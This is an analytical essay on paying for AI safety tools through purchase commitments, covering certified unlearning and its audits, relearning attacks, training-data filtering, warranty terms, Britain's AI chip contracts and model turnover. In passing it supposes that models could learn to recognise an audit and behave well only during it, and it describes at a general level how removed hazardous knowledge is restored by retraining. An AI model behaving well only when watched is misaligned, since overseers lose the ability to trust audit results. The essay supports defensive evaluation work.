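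AI developers might object to letting outsiders run secret tests on their models. Until recently, either the tester had to show the developer its questions or the developer had to hand over its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both, which Google DeepMind tried in August with Singapore's AI safety institute and other partners. They ran the model on the questions inside a sealed computing environment, where the testers couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. The same arrangement might let a white-box tool examine a commercial model, but the tool would also have to run inside the sealed environment, and the pilot used only prompts.

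### Buying now or waiting

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants the American government to act soon. Its memo, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, lists advance market commitments (AMCs) among the ways to speed up the field and suggests that federal agencies become early buyers of interpretability tools. The memo cites a projection that it could take five to ten years to understand models' internal workings reliably. It warns that extremely capable systems may arrive before then, and that governments would have to choose between using systems that nobody understands and falling behind.

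AuditBench gives another reason to buy now. Text completion helped the agent only after the researchers built software to write the prompts, and the output of the white-box tools needed several rounds of filtering before an agent could use it. Researchers have little reason to do this kind of product development when their careers depend on new methods. A promise to pay for uplift would reward that work directly.

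An AMC costs a donor little if no tool ever passes the test. The main danger is that the test is unsound and a tool passes that doesn't help. The donor would then pay for it, auditors might trust it, and a developer could point to the certificate when people asked whether its model was safe. On present evidence this danger is considerable. The federation concedes in its memo that standard measures of interpretability may be premature, and a tool that passes today may not work on the next generation of models.

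Waiting also has a drawback, because the tests are unlikely to improve much unless somebody pays for them. Frontier's early purchases probably helped create rules for measuring carbon removal, and a safety fund could do the same for auditing. Schmidt Sciences is already proceeding in stages. It is offering grants of $300,000 to $1 million for new methods and says it may invest much more if it sees signs of meaningful progress.

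The evidence favours a similar order for a purchase commitment, starting with small prepurchases, as Frontier did. Meanwhile, the buyer could publish a draft profile and pay red teams to build test models. It would sign the large commitment only after some tool had beaten the free methods on the hardest planted behaviours and given at least some uplift on natural ones. Until then, though, a start-up could show investors only the buyer's stated intentions, which they would be right to discount.

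## Buying certified unlearning

A buyer of certified unlearning could write a mathematical bound into the contract, whereas a buyer of interpretability tools has to build its own test of success. But the bound covers only the removal of data, and many buyers want something else removed. People use "unlearning" for three different products, so a buyer could pay for the wrong one if the contract doesn't specify which.

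### Erasing records, blocking copies and removing knowledge

The oldest use of unlearning is erasing a person's data. European law lets people demand that a company delete their personal data, and researchers developed unlearning largely so that companies could comply without scrapping the whole model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is still unsettled whether this right extends to trained models. The buyer can at least list the records to erase. But the contract has to cover more than the model, because many AI products also keep search indexes, caches and long-term memories. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) warns that a deleted record can return from any of these.

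Owners of copyrighted works care mostly about what a model produces, and deleting their files may not change its output. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator whose developers used no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him, because he appeared in people's personal photographs. A filter that blocks close copies may serve the owner better, though it will be imperfect. American courts judge case by case whether two works are too similar, and no program can apply that test. A contract could more safely require the filter to block verbatim copies.

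Dangerous knowledge is the hardest target to specify, because a model may have learned it in pieces from thousands of documents that nobody can list. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) rates how deep the removal has to go for each kind of target. The table lists these ratings beside the tests that Xu and colleagues would put first.

| Product | What the buyer can name | Depth of removal needed | Main tests |
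|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing personal data | Particular records | Weaker traces inside the model as well as different answers | Can anyone recover the data? Do copies survive elsewhere in the system? |
| Removing copyrighted text | Particular works | Blocking the output can be enough | Does the model reproduce the work? Has it lost anything unrelated? |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | A subject | The model should match one that never saw the material | Can a determined attacker bring the knowledge back? |

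Shankar and colleagues found no method that reliably reaches the depth in the last row.

### Exact and certified unlearning

Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the unwanted data. A developer can reduce the cost by splitting its training data into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. To delete one record, it retrains only one of the 20 models. The combined answers are less accurate because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. The developer also can't apply this scheme to a model it has already trained in the ordinary way.

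Approximate unlearning alters the existing model instead. Most approximate methods offer no guarantee. Certified unlearning does, and its guarantee uses two numbers, ε and δ. Training involves chance, so the same data and the same procedure produce a slightly different model each time. Let U be the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure and R a model trained without the deleted data. The procedure is certified if, for every set S of possible models,

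Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R swapped. When both numbers are zero, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

Suppose a developer has removed Ana's medical record from a model. An investigator's test for traces of the record wrongly flags 5% of models that were never trained on the record. The table shows how many unlearned models the test could flag when δ is zero.

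| ε | Largest share of unlearned models the test could flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.996% |

At ε = 0.1, a flag gives the investigator almost no information about whether the model once contained Ana's record. At ε = 3, the test could be right nearly every time, and at ε = 10 the certificate is worthless. The other number, δ, adds a small allowance, such as one in 100,000, to each of these limits. If a contract requires "certified" unlearning but sets no ceiling on ε and δ, a supplier can meet it without guaranteeing anything meaningful.

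### Which models the proofs cover

Most of the proofs assume that the training problem is convex. The error then has a single lowest point, like the bottom of a bowl, and training moves the model towards it. Removing a record shifts the bottom slightly, and a mathematician can calculate how far. Simple statistical models meet this condition, but language models and other deep neural networks don't. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) acknowledges that all the earlier theoretical work it cites assumes convexity, and the review *SoK* (2026) concludes that methods that assume it scale poorly to deep networks.

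A few newer proofs do without it. Some still require a bound on how sharply the slope of the error can change, which is hard to compute for a modern network. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement too. Its method, model clipping, limits the size of the model's parameters and adds enough random noise to hide what the deleted data contributed. It then trains the model further on the remaining data to recover lost performance.

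A certificate for a language model is possible in theory, but the added noise can destroy much of what the model has learned. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) proposes adding the noise to one part of the model's parameters at a time. But in November, *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) still described the conditions for certification as often impractical, and uncertified methods as the default for language models. It offers a weaker substitute, in which the developer can compute, for each example, a limit on how far the altered model is from a retrained one. A buyer might accept that limit as a first milestone, while fully certified deletion from a large language model is still a research goal.

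### Why a data certificate doesn't remove a capability

A certificate guarantees that an unlearned model behaves much like one retrained without the deleted data, but the retrained model may be dangerous too. Suppose a developer deletes 500 papers on virology, but textbooks and news reports still teach the model enough that 60% of retrained models could help with a dangerous task. Because the guarantee works in both directions, at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 at least 56% of the unlearned models must be able to help as well. A stricter certificate would bring that minimum closer to 60%.

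The developer could delete more papers, but deleting too few would leave the knowledge in place, and deleting too many would remove ordinary biology. Bogen and colleagues add that a model can work out an answer it never saw by combining what it learned from similar material with facts in the user's question.

Another kind of certificate is based on what the model produces. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) puts a statistical ceiling on how often an image generator still produces a removed concept, such as violence. This is closer to what a safety buyer wants, but the ceiling is high. In the paper's example, at 99% confidence, the allowances for sampling and classifier errors add up to 31 percentage points, so a model that produced no violent images during the test would still have a certified ceiling of 31%. The ceiling also applies only to prompts like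 those in the test, and an attacker would choose different ones.

For dangerous knowledge, the contract has to specify a test of the capability itself. A data certificate could be a useful supplement, but the buyer shouldn't pay extra for it.

### What audits can establish

A supplier might claim a certificate that doesn't hold. In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo published a way to check such claims in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. They trained a small image classifier many times. In each run, they added a random half of a set of candidate images to the training data, had the algorithm unlearn that half, and tried to guess from the finished model which images had been included. If unlearning works, the guesses should be no better than chance. From the number of correct guesses, they calculated a lower bound on the true ε with 95% confidence.

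| Method | Does a proof cover this classifier? | Measured ε, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Model clipping | Yes | About 0 |
| Further training on the remaining images | No | 81.5 |
| Training in reverse on the deleted images, then on the rest | No | 79.5 |
| Hessian-based update | No, its proof requires convexity | 142.5 |

These figures are for images deleted at random. Rewind-to-delete, another certified method, also produced very small values, while uncertified methods often exceeded 50 to 60. The Hessian-based method has the worst score in the table despite its proof, because Sarmasarkar and colleagues used it on a model that the proof doesn't cover. A contract should therefore require the supplier to show that every assumption behind its certificate holds for the model it delivers.

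The gap between certified and uncertified methods is less clear than these results suggest. Two of the three auditors helped to invent model clipping. They also tested certified methods on six large batches of images and uncertified ones on thousands of single images, arguing that certified methods leave too little trace of any one image to detect. By their formula, even perfect guessing with six batches would have shown an ε of only about 3, so part of the gap comes from the test. Model clipping also scored near zero when its settings allowed an ε of 100,000, a level at which the certificate guarantees nothing. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditors failed to detect the leak.

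The uncertified methods weren't always bad. On a small model that predicts Shakespeare's text letter by letter, the audit measured only 0.17 for reverse training. The auditors didn't try any certified method on text. A verifier could use an audit like this to reject a false certificate, but shouldn't treat a pass as proof. The verifier would have to run the audit on a small copy of the system, because each test takes dozens of rounds of training and unlearning, sometimes well over a hundred.

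For language models, the evidence comes from uncertified methods. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, November 2026) tested eleven such methods on a benchmark of biographies of invented authors and scored each on four criteria.

| Criterion | Passed | Partly passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model no longer gives the deleted facts | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| It still gives the facts it should keep | 1 | 0 | 10 |
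| Outsiders can't tell from its answers what it has unlearned | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The developer can show that it treated the deleted data differently | 8 | 0 | 3 |

None of the eleven methods passed all four tests, though four passed three. The most common failure was collateral damage to facts the model was supposed to keep. A buyer who tested only for forgetting would have paid for seven of the methods, six of which caused this damage.

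Tiwary and colleagues then used an add-on that rejects the original model's draft answer if it resembles the material meant to be deleted. This raised average scores for forgetting and retention from roughly 0.75 to 0.90, but the original model is still running and still contains the data. That might suit a copyright owner, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who had asked for deletion. A contract to erase personal data should require the developer to stop using the old model altogether.

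Tests of a model's answers can miss information that the model still retains. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of unlearned language models. The classifier could still identify the texts that unlearning was supposed to remove, even when standard scores indicated success. The more information an unlearned model still shared with the original, the more vulnerable it was to known attacks that reconstruct deleted text. The verifier should run such a check at acceptance, since it requires only the original and unlearned models and no retraining.

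### How removed knowledge returns

The best-known evidence that unlearning can be reversed comes from *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024). Deeb and Roger had models unlearn a set of facts, retaught them some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. For information from the models' original training, their accuracy reached more than 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same training. Deeb and Roger concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. Some of that accuracy could come from guessing, since a model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25%, which is 43% of the original model's accuracy if the original scored 58%. Even so, 88% is much closer to full recovery than to guessing.

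Defences have improved since. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to which parts of a model's internal activity unlearning changes. That activity varies a great deal in a few directions and a little in many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly alters the few strong directions, which relearning quickly restores. The paper's method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), works on the weaker ones. The table shows the percentage of questions an eight-billion-parameter model answered correctly. The security questions cover hacking, the knowledge the researchers wanted to remove.

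| Method | Security questions after unlearning | Security questions after relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU, a standard method | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking with an earlier defence | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| The same with MCU added | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

The standard method lost nearly all its effect. The best combination kept most of its effect and did almost no harm to general knowledge. A purchase commitment could reward this progress, but the figures come from one attack on a fairly small model, and a different attacker might do better. Shankar and colleagues surveyed work up to the middle of 2026 and concluded that no method they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

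Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. Companies routinely fine-tune models, training them a little more on their own material, and Xiao and colleagues note that this can undo unlearning even when the material is unrelated to what was removed. In their survey, Xu and colleagues examined the tests in nine prominent studies and found that three only partly tested whether removal lasted through later changes, while six did not test this at all. They recommend repeating the tests on a schedule.

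Later training can't weaken a valid data certificate unless the deleted data comes back. The guarantee covers every test the investigator in the earlier example could run, including fine-tuning the certified model to try to reveal Ana's record. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends the guarantee to models that keep learning new tasks and receiving deletion requests, and finds a trade-off between certified deletion and remembering earlier tasks. So a warranty on certified deletion mainly has to cover mistakes in the proof and the return of the record through new data, while a warranty on removed knowledge has to cover almost everything that happens to the model.

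### Filtering the training data as a rival product

A developer can avoid the problem by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect keywords, about 8% of the total. The stricter filter removed all of these. In a milder version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

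The researchers used harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards at the time, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject.

| | Circuit breaking | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Can it fix a model already in use? | Yes | No, the developer must train a new one |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text | Quickly undid it | Did not restore the knowledge |
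| Deliberate retraining on the removed subject | Much less resistant | Resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |
| Dangerous text supplied in the conversation | The model struggled to use it | The model could use it |

Filtering resisted retraining more than ten times as well as the safeguards applied after training. The two methods also worked well together, although no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and supplied it with the relevant text. The models were small. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

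A contract that paid only for "unlearning" would exclude models trained on filtered data, which are probably the best available product. The buyer should pay for any model that passes the test, whether the supplier altered an old model or trained a new one. If a developer was already going to spend $100 million on computing for its next model, filtering would add less than $1 million. Retraining an existing model just to remove something would cost the full $100 million, so unlearning would sell even at a high price. I expect filtering to win most of the money for future models and unlearning to compete for models already in use.

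A buyer who pays for filtering may reward developers for something they would have done anyway. O'Brien and colleagues list several leading developers that already mention filtering their data for harmful content, though none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filter worked. A contract could make payment conditional on publishing those details, without the dangerous specifics, so that the buyer at least gets something new.

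### Warranty, retests and holdback

Frontier pays for stored carbon in full on delivery and is owed a refund if the supplier is at fault. Those terms would suit unlearning badly. Unlearning could be reversed within months, and a small supplier might have spent the money by then, so it is safer for the buyer to hold back part of the payment.

Suppose the price is 100, in any currency. The supplier gets 40 when the model passes its acceptance test, then 20 at the end of each of the next three years if it passes again. Suppose also a 20% chance each year of a permanent reversal, after which payments stop.

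| Payment | Chance of receiving it | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|
| 40 at acceptance | 100% | 40.0 |
| 20 after one year | 80% | 16.0 |
| 20 after two years | 64% | 12.8 |
| 20 after three years | 51.2% | 10.2 |
| Total: 100 | | 79.0 |

The expected payment is about 79 for a supplier whose product has a 20% yearly risk, 98 for one with a 2% risk, and 58 for one with a 50% risk. If the buyer paid everything on delivery, all three would get 100 and would earn nothing extra by making removal last. The holdback also raises the price. A supplier with a 20% risk that needed to earn 100 on average would ask for about 127, and more if it had to borrow while waiting for the held-back money.

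The retest should repeat the acceptance test with fresh questions. Xu and colleagues propose a suitable rule, under which a model passes only if little of the target knowledge remains, it keeps its other abilities, and unrelated knowledge has hardly changed. The model must meet all three conditions under every attack and at every date listed in the contract. The test should include an attempt to restore the removed knowledge. The contract should fix, at signing, how much computing and training text the attacker can use, so that the buyer can't avoid paying by ordering a much larger attack. Within those limits, the verifier could use the latest methods.

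Chance can also make a sound product fail these tests. O'Brien and colleagues used a set of 868 four-option questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. A model that only guessed would usually score between 22% and 28% on it, so a perfect product would often fail if the pass mark were 26%. If a sound product wrongly failed each retest 5% of the time, the supplier's expected payment would drop from 79 to about 75.5. The contract should set the pass mark a few points above guessing and allow a second test before payments stop.

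A replacement duty makes the arrangement better for both sides. When a model fails, the supplier gets perhaps 60 days to repeat the removal, and the payments resume if the repaired model passes. The buyer would then have a working product again instead of just keeping its money. If the supplier could repair three out of four reversals, its yearly risk of losing the payments would fall from 20% to 5%, and the expected payment would rise to 94 before the cost of repairs.

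The warranty could last three years, or until the developer replaces the model, which may well happen sooner.

### When the customer's own change causes the reversal

The company that runs the model will usually want to fine-tune it, and the supplier has no control over that. A warranty that excluded all fine-tuning would be nearly useless, because fine-tuning is normal use and the product should withstand it. But a warranty that covered all fine-tuning would make the supplier pay when a customer trained the model on the material the supplier had removed.

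The contract could list permitted changes, such as fine-tuning up to a stated amount on data filtered to exclude the dangerous subject. The customer would have to tell the verifier about each change and submit the model for a retest before deploying it. The verifier would keep a sealed copy of the model as accepted. If the customer's version failed the retest, the verifier could run the same test on the sealed copy to see whether the customer's changes were the cause.

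| What the verifier finds | Supplier's remaining payments | Who pays for the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The sealed copy fails too | Stop until repaired | Supplier |
| Only the changed model fails, after a permitted change | Stop until repaired | Supplier |
| Only the changed model fails, after a change outside the list | Continue | Customer |
| The customer changed the model without telling the verifier | Continue | Customer |

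If a charitable fund is the buyer and an AI company is the customer, the company should also refund any payment the fund has to make for a removal the company undid. Otherwise the company could take credit for a safer model, restore the knowledge because it was commercially useful, and leave the fund to pay for the removal.

The sealed copy needs protection because, according to *TRACE* (2026), someone who has a model from both before and after unlearning can reconstruct much of the deleted text. The verifier needs the original model only for the acceptance test, so it should destroy its copy after the test and keep the altered model under strict access rules.

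### Open-weight models

These terms assume that somebody controls the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, retrain the model and share the result. The developer can't recall the copies, and the verifier can't find them all to retest. Nobody could honestly promise that removed knowledge will stay removed from every copy for three years. The supplier couldn't meet the replacement duty either, because releasing a corrected version wouldn't fix the copies people already have.

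A supplier could still promise that the model, as published, will withstand a stated amount of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, and that an attacker who can run 100 could easily run a few thousand more. They think good training material may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless biology, chemistry and security datasets and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. The contract should therefore limit the training material, as well as the number of steps, in the attacks that the promise covers.

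The buyer could still hold back part of the price for a fixed period and invite approved researchers to try to break the model within those limits. If the researchers succeeded, the supplier would lose the holdback, but neither side could undo the release. The buyer should therefore require the hardest tests before publication. It should also pay nothing for a model whose weights are already public when testing begins, unless the supplier can show that the published version passes.

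## Britain's commitment to buy AI chips and the problem of model turnover

A warranty on an unlearned model is worth little once the developer has replaced the model. Interpretability tools also lose value when models are replaced, so a contract that takes years to fulfil may deliver a tool for models nobody uses any more. The British government took a similar risk in November 2025, when it promised to buy AI chips that start-ups had not yet finished, in a market where rival chips keep improving.

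### From pledge to contracts

In the press release *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*, the UK government pledged to spend up to £100 million as the "first customer" for British start-ups building AI hardware. It wanted chips for inference, which means running a finished AI model rather than training one. According to the Ars Technica article *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, ministers modelled the promise on the purchase of Covid vaccines. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, conceded that the sum "sounds small" beside American and Chinese spending.

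The promise wasn't yet binding. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a House of Lords committee that it was "subject to due diligence" and that purchases would follow once a company reached a high-performance benchmark (Narayan 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*). A start-up that began building because of the promise had no contract to enforce, so it still faced the hold-up problem.

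In June 2026 Keir Starmer's government raised the commitment to £150 million. Under the *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), the chips would go into a new £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers and small companies free computing. The *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to possible hosts for the machine, splits the rest of the budget, with £250 million for a later purchase of specialised hardware and £350 million for the data centre and equipment from established suppliers.

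The government published little of the technical standard. In June it said that the chips would have to meet technical specifications agreed in advance, and that it wanted hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". The press release with that wording, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, gives no figure and does not specify whether "current" means on the day of the award or the day of delivery. If the detailed specification stays confidential, outsiders will not be able to check whether the chips met it.

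Ministers had planned to award the contracts that summer. They missed the date, and in the meantime Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister. A new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade took over the work, but Narayan stayed on as AI minister. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (September 2026) congratulates him on a new role attending Cabinet.

The commitment survived, and on 6 December the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million*, 2026). These contracts resemble offtake agreements more than an open AMC because the government chose its suppliers before they delivered.

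The winners have different designs for the same job. Lumai performs some calculations with light instead of electricity. OLIX makes specialised silicon chips and uses light to carry data between them, according to UKTN's *UK chip firm OLIX valued at more than £2bn after major investment* (2026). Fractile says its chips run models faster and more cheaply than those of Nvidia, the market leader. A specification written around one of these approaches would probably have excluded the other two.

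### What the short interval saved and what it cost

Just over a year passed between the pledge and the contracts, and the notice to hosts says the chips will go live in early 2028, about 14 months after the award. This short schedule makes the specification much easier to write, but the buyer must still guess how fast rival chips will improve. Suppose the best rivals double in performance every two years. A chip that was 1.5 times as good as them in December 2026 would only match them by February 2028. A buyer who wants the chip to be better than its rivals when it goes live has to ask for a larger lead at the start.

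| Time from contract to use | Multiple of today's best needed to keep level, if rivals double every 24 months | If they double every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Five years | 5.7 | 10.1 |

A wrong guess about the rivals hardly matters over 14 months, but over five years it could lead the buyer to demand a chip that nobody can make, or to pay for one barely half as good as the competition.

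The drawback is that only firms with a design well under way can compete. The government warned in June that new chips can take years and millions of pounds to develop before anyone knows whether they work. *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations* (Pratty, 2026) reports that Fractile was founded in 2022, and the June plan had already named all three eventual winners among Britain's leading chip firms. Like the pneumococcal pilot, the commitment was aimed at products that were already close to being developed.

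It's also unclear how much the winners needed the money. The original pledge was meant for start-ups that "struggle to get off the ground without investment", as ministers repeated to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, 2025). But OLIX raised $312 million in August 2026. Fractile raised more than £500 million in November, at a valuation above £5 billion, according to government figures in EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). The contracts average £49 million per company, about a tenth of what Fractile raised.

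The pledge may have helped the companies raise these sums, since investors prefer companies that have a customer. Lumai welcomed it as a "significant signal of intent" in *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025). But investors were investing heavily in AI chips everywhere, and nobody has shown what the pledge added.

The government limited its risk by making the new chips one part of a larger machine. Conventional processors from an established supplier will form the "spine" described in the notice, so the supercomputer should still be useful if one of the new designs performs poorly. The government is also paying separately for places to test hardware. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) lists £25 million to expand a laboratory that evaluates inference systems and £9.8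 million for a machine at Durham University where companies can run real AI workloads. Together these are nearly a quarter of the value of the contracts.

A conflict of interest remains. The state's Sovereign AI fund has invested in both OLIX and Fractile, and Computer Weekly reports that it typically takes equity stakes. The fund joined Fractile's funding round less than four weeks before the government announced the contracts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Unless an outside verifier runs the acceptance tests, the government will be judging products from companies in which it has a stake, and it will be tempted to pass a weak chip.

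### Which parts of a safety tool a new model breaks

A chip can still run new models after better chips come out, but a safety tool may not work on new models at all, because parts of it depend on the internal details of one model.

Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind AuditBench, has 80 layers, each of which represents every word fragment as a list of 8,192 numbers, h. The simplest tool trained to read this activity is a second list, w, with one weight for each number. To get the score, w · h, each number is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. A high score might mean that the model is lying.

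Training determines what each position in the list stands for, and a new model's training will produce a different arrangement. The old reader can't produce a score if the new model's list has a different length, and even if the length is the same, the score is probably meaningless. Real models differ in complicated ways, but even if the new model represented everything just as the old one did, only rotated, so that its activity was Qh for some rotation Q, the supplier would still need fresh examples to find the correct reader, Qw.

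Sparse autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale, because each one is a dictionary of thousands of patterns learned from a particular layer of a particular model. For a new model, the supplier has to learn the patterns and work out what each one means all over again. If a developer only trains an existing model a little further, the old reader or dictionary may still partly work, but the auditor has to test it to find out.

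| Component | What the supplier or verifier must do for a new model |
|---|---|
| Trained reader, activation oracle or steering signal | Train it again on the new model's activity |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learn and label a new dictionary |
| Unlearned set of weights | Repeat the removal, or filter the new model's training data |
| Filter for dangerous training data | Little, apart from covering new sources |
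| Black-box tool, such as text completion | Check that the developer still allows the same kind of access |
| Auditing agent | Little, and it can itself run on a newer model |
| Test method | Plant the behaviours again, or rerun the prompts |

An unlearned model loses the most value when models are replaced, because the product is the weights themselves. If the developer trains the next model on the original data, the dangerous knowledge returns in full. Buying unlearning therefore means buying a service that someone has to perform on each model, whereas a data filter can be reused.

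The black-box tools that carry over easily to new models also did best in AuditBench, so for now a supplier of white-box tools has to overcome both a lower success rate and the higher cost of updating them as models change.

### Fifteen releases in five years

Anthropic's releases in 2026 illustrate the pace of model turnover. In April it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations only. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use, as announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. By early December its strongest public model was Claude Fable 5.2. These three releases came about four months apart on average, and at that rate a five-year contract would span about 15 releases.

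Some of these would be updates that need less work than a new model, and the pace could slow. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Even at half the rate, the contract would outlast seven models.

An auditor needs a working tool to be available as much of the time as possible. If developers release a model every T days and the supplier takes d days to adapt the tool, the tool covers the newest model 1 − d/T of the time. With a release every 120 days, a supplier who needs 30 days covers the newest model three quarters of the time, and one who needs 60 days covers it half the time. A supplier who needs 120 days is always one model behind. These figures overstate how useful the tool is, because an audit is most valuable before release, when the developer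 can still fix any problems found.

### Methods age as well

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the most prominent in the field, changed its priorities. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team is moving from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team is having more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

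A buyer who had promised in 2024 to pay for a full account of a model's mechanisms would now be waiting for something that a leading team no longer treats as its main goal. *Pulling on AI safety with money* suggests $1.2 billion for automated circuit tracing, and that commitment carries some of the same risk because it is tied to a specific technique.

It would be just as unwise to rewrite the contract around the new favourite, natural-language autoencoders, which put a model's internal activity into words. They gave no measurable help in the CHIVE experiments. Those experiments tested a different task from monitoring, so the result doesn't contradict the monitoring finding, but the contrast shows why a buyer should reward results on its own test rather than follow a laboratory's change of direction.

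The new priorities also affect which tools are worth buying. Anthropic is already building text-based monitors for itself, so a donor would do better to pay for tools that serve outside auditors or work on several companies' models.

### What flexibility costs

A buyer could deal with all this by reserving the right to update the specification. But that would bring back the hold-up problem, because the buyer could raise the standard after the supplier had built the tool.

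The start-up from the first section helps show the size of the problem. It spends $60 million on development, which has a 50% chance of success, and if it succeeds, it spends another $20 million to supply a tool worth $200 million. Suppose a successful tool also has a 20% chance of being obsolete, and therefore worthless, by the time it is ready. If q is the chance of being paid, the start-up breaks even at a price of 60/q + 20, in millions of dollars.

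| Terms | Break-even price | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays for any tool that works, even if it is obsolete | $140 million | $10.0 million |
| Buyer pays only if the tool is still useful | $170 million | $12.0 million |
| The same, but the supplier also fears a 10% chance of unfair rejection | $187 million | $5.3 million |
| Buyer pays only if the tool is still useful, and the supplier spends $5 million more to cut the risk of obsolescence to 5% | $157 million | $20.5 million |

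Flexibility saves the buyer surprisingly little, even if the buyer uses it honestly. The buyer no longer pays for useless tools, but the supplier charges more for the useful ones to cover the risk. The only real saving is the $20 million it would have cost to supply an obsolete product. A modest suspicion that the buyer will cheat causes a loss larger than that saving, even if the suspicion is groundless.

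The last row is the best argument for putting the risk on the supplier. A supplier has a reason to build a tool that adapts easily only if it loses the sale when the tool is obsolete. So the supplier should bear the risks it can reduce, such as choosing a method that soon becomes outdated or writing software that is hard to move to a new model. The contract should protect the supplier if the buyer changes its mind, because the supplier can do nothing about that.

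### Function, test models and porting

A contract that specifies what the tool must do and leaves the method to the supplier follows this division. The supplier can abandon a failing technique without asking permission, and the buyer gains no new way out because the terms stay fixed after signing. The protection is incomplete, because a tool that meets a functional standard on a 2026 model may fail on a 2028 one. The function itself can also become less useful if, for example, models learn to recognise an audit and behave well during it.

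Testing on the newest models at delivery deals with the first of these gaps, but the buyer could cheat by choosing whichever recent model suits the tool least, or by delaying the test until a harder one came out. The contract can prevent this with a fixed rule, such as using the most capable model that each of three named developers released at least 90 days before the test. The supplier would choose the test date within an agreed period. The rule also has to define "released". A definition that counted only models on general sale would have excluded Mythos Preview in April, although selected organisations were already using it.

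Planting a behaviour in a commercial model requires the developer's help. Without that help, a verifier could use the newest open models, but these usually trail the best commercial ones. It could also run a CHIVE-style test, which needs no planted behaviour, though testing a white-box tool this way would still require the developer's permission.

After delivery, the supplier should have a porting duty, which requires it to make the tool work on each new model within a set number of days. The time limit should run from the day the developer gives the supplier access, not from the release date. Otherwise a developer that disliked being audited could put the supplier in breach by withholding access, and would save money by doing so if it contributes to the fund. Developers could agree to give access 30 days before release, so that a supplier with a 30-day limit would finish by launch.

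A single price for five years of porting would be risky because the total cost depends on how many models are released. If each port costs $400,000, 15 releases would cost $6 million, but monthly releases would cost $24 million. A fixed fee for each successful port removes this risk and still rewards a supplier whose tool is cheap to adapt. A supplier that misses a deadline should lose only the fee for that model, because if it could also lose all earlier payments, the buyer would have a reason to want it to fail.

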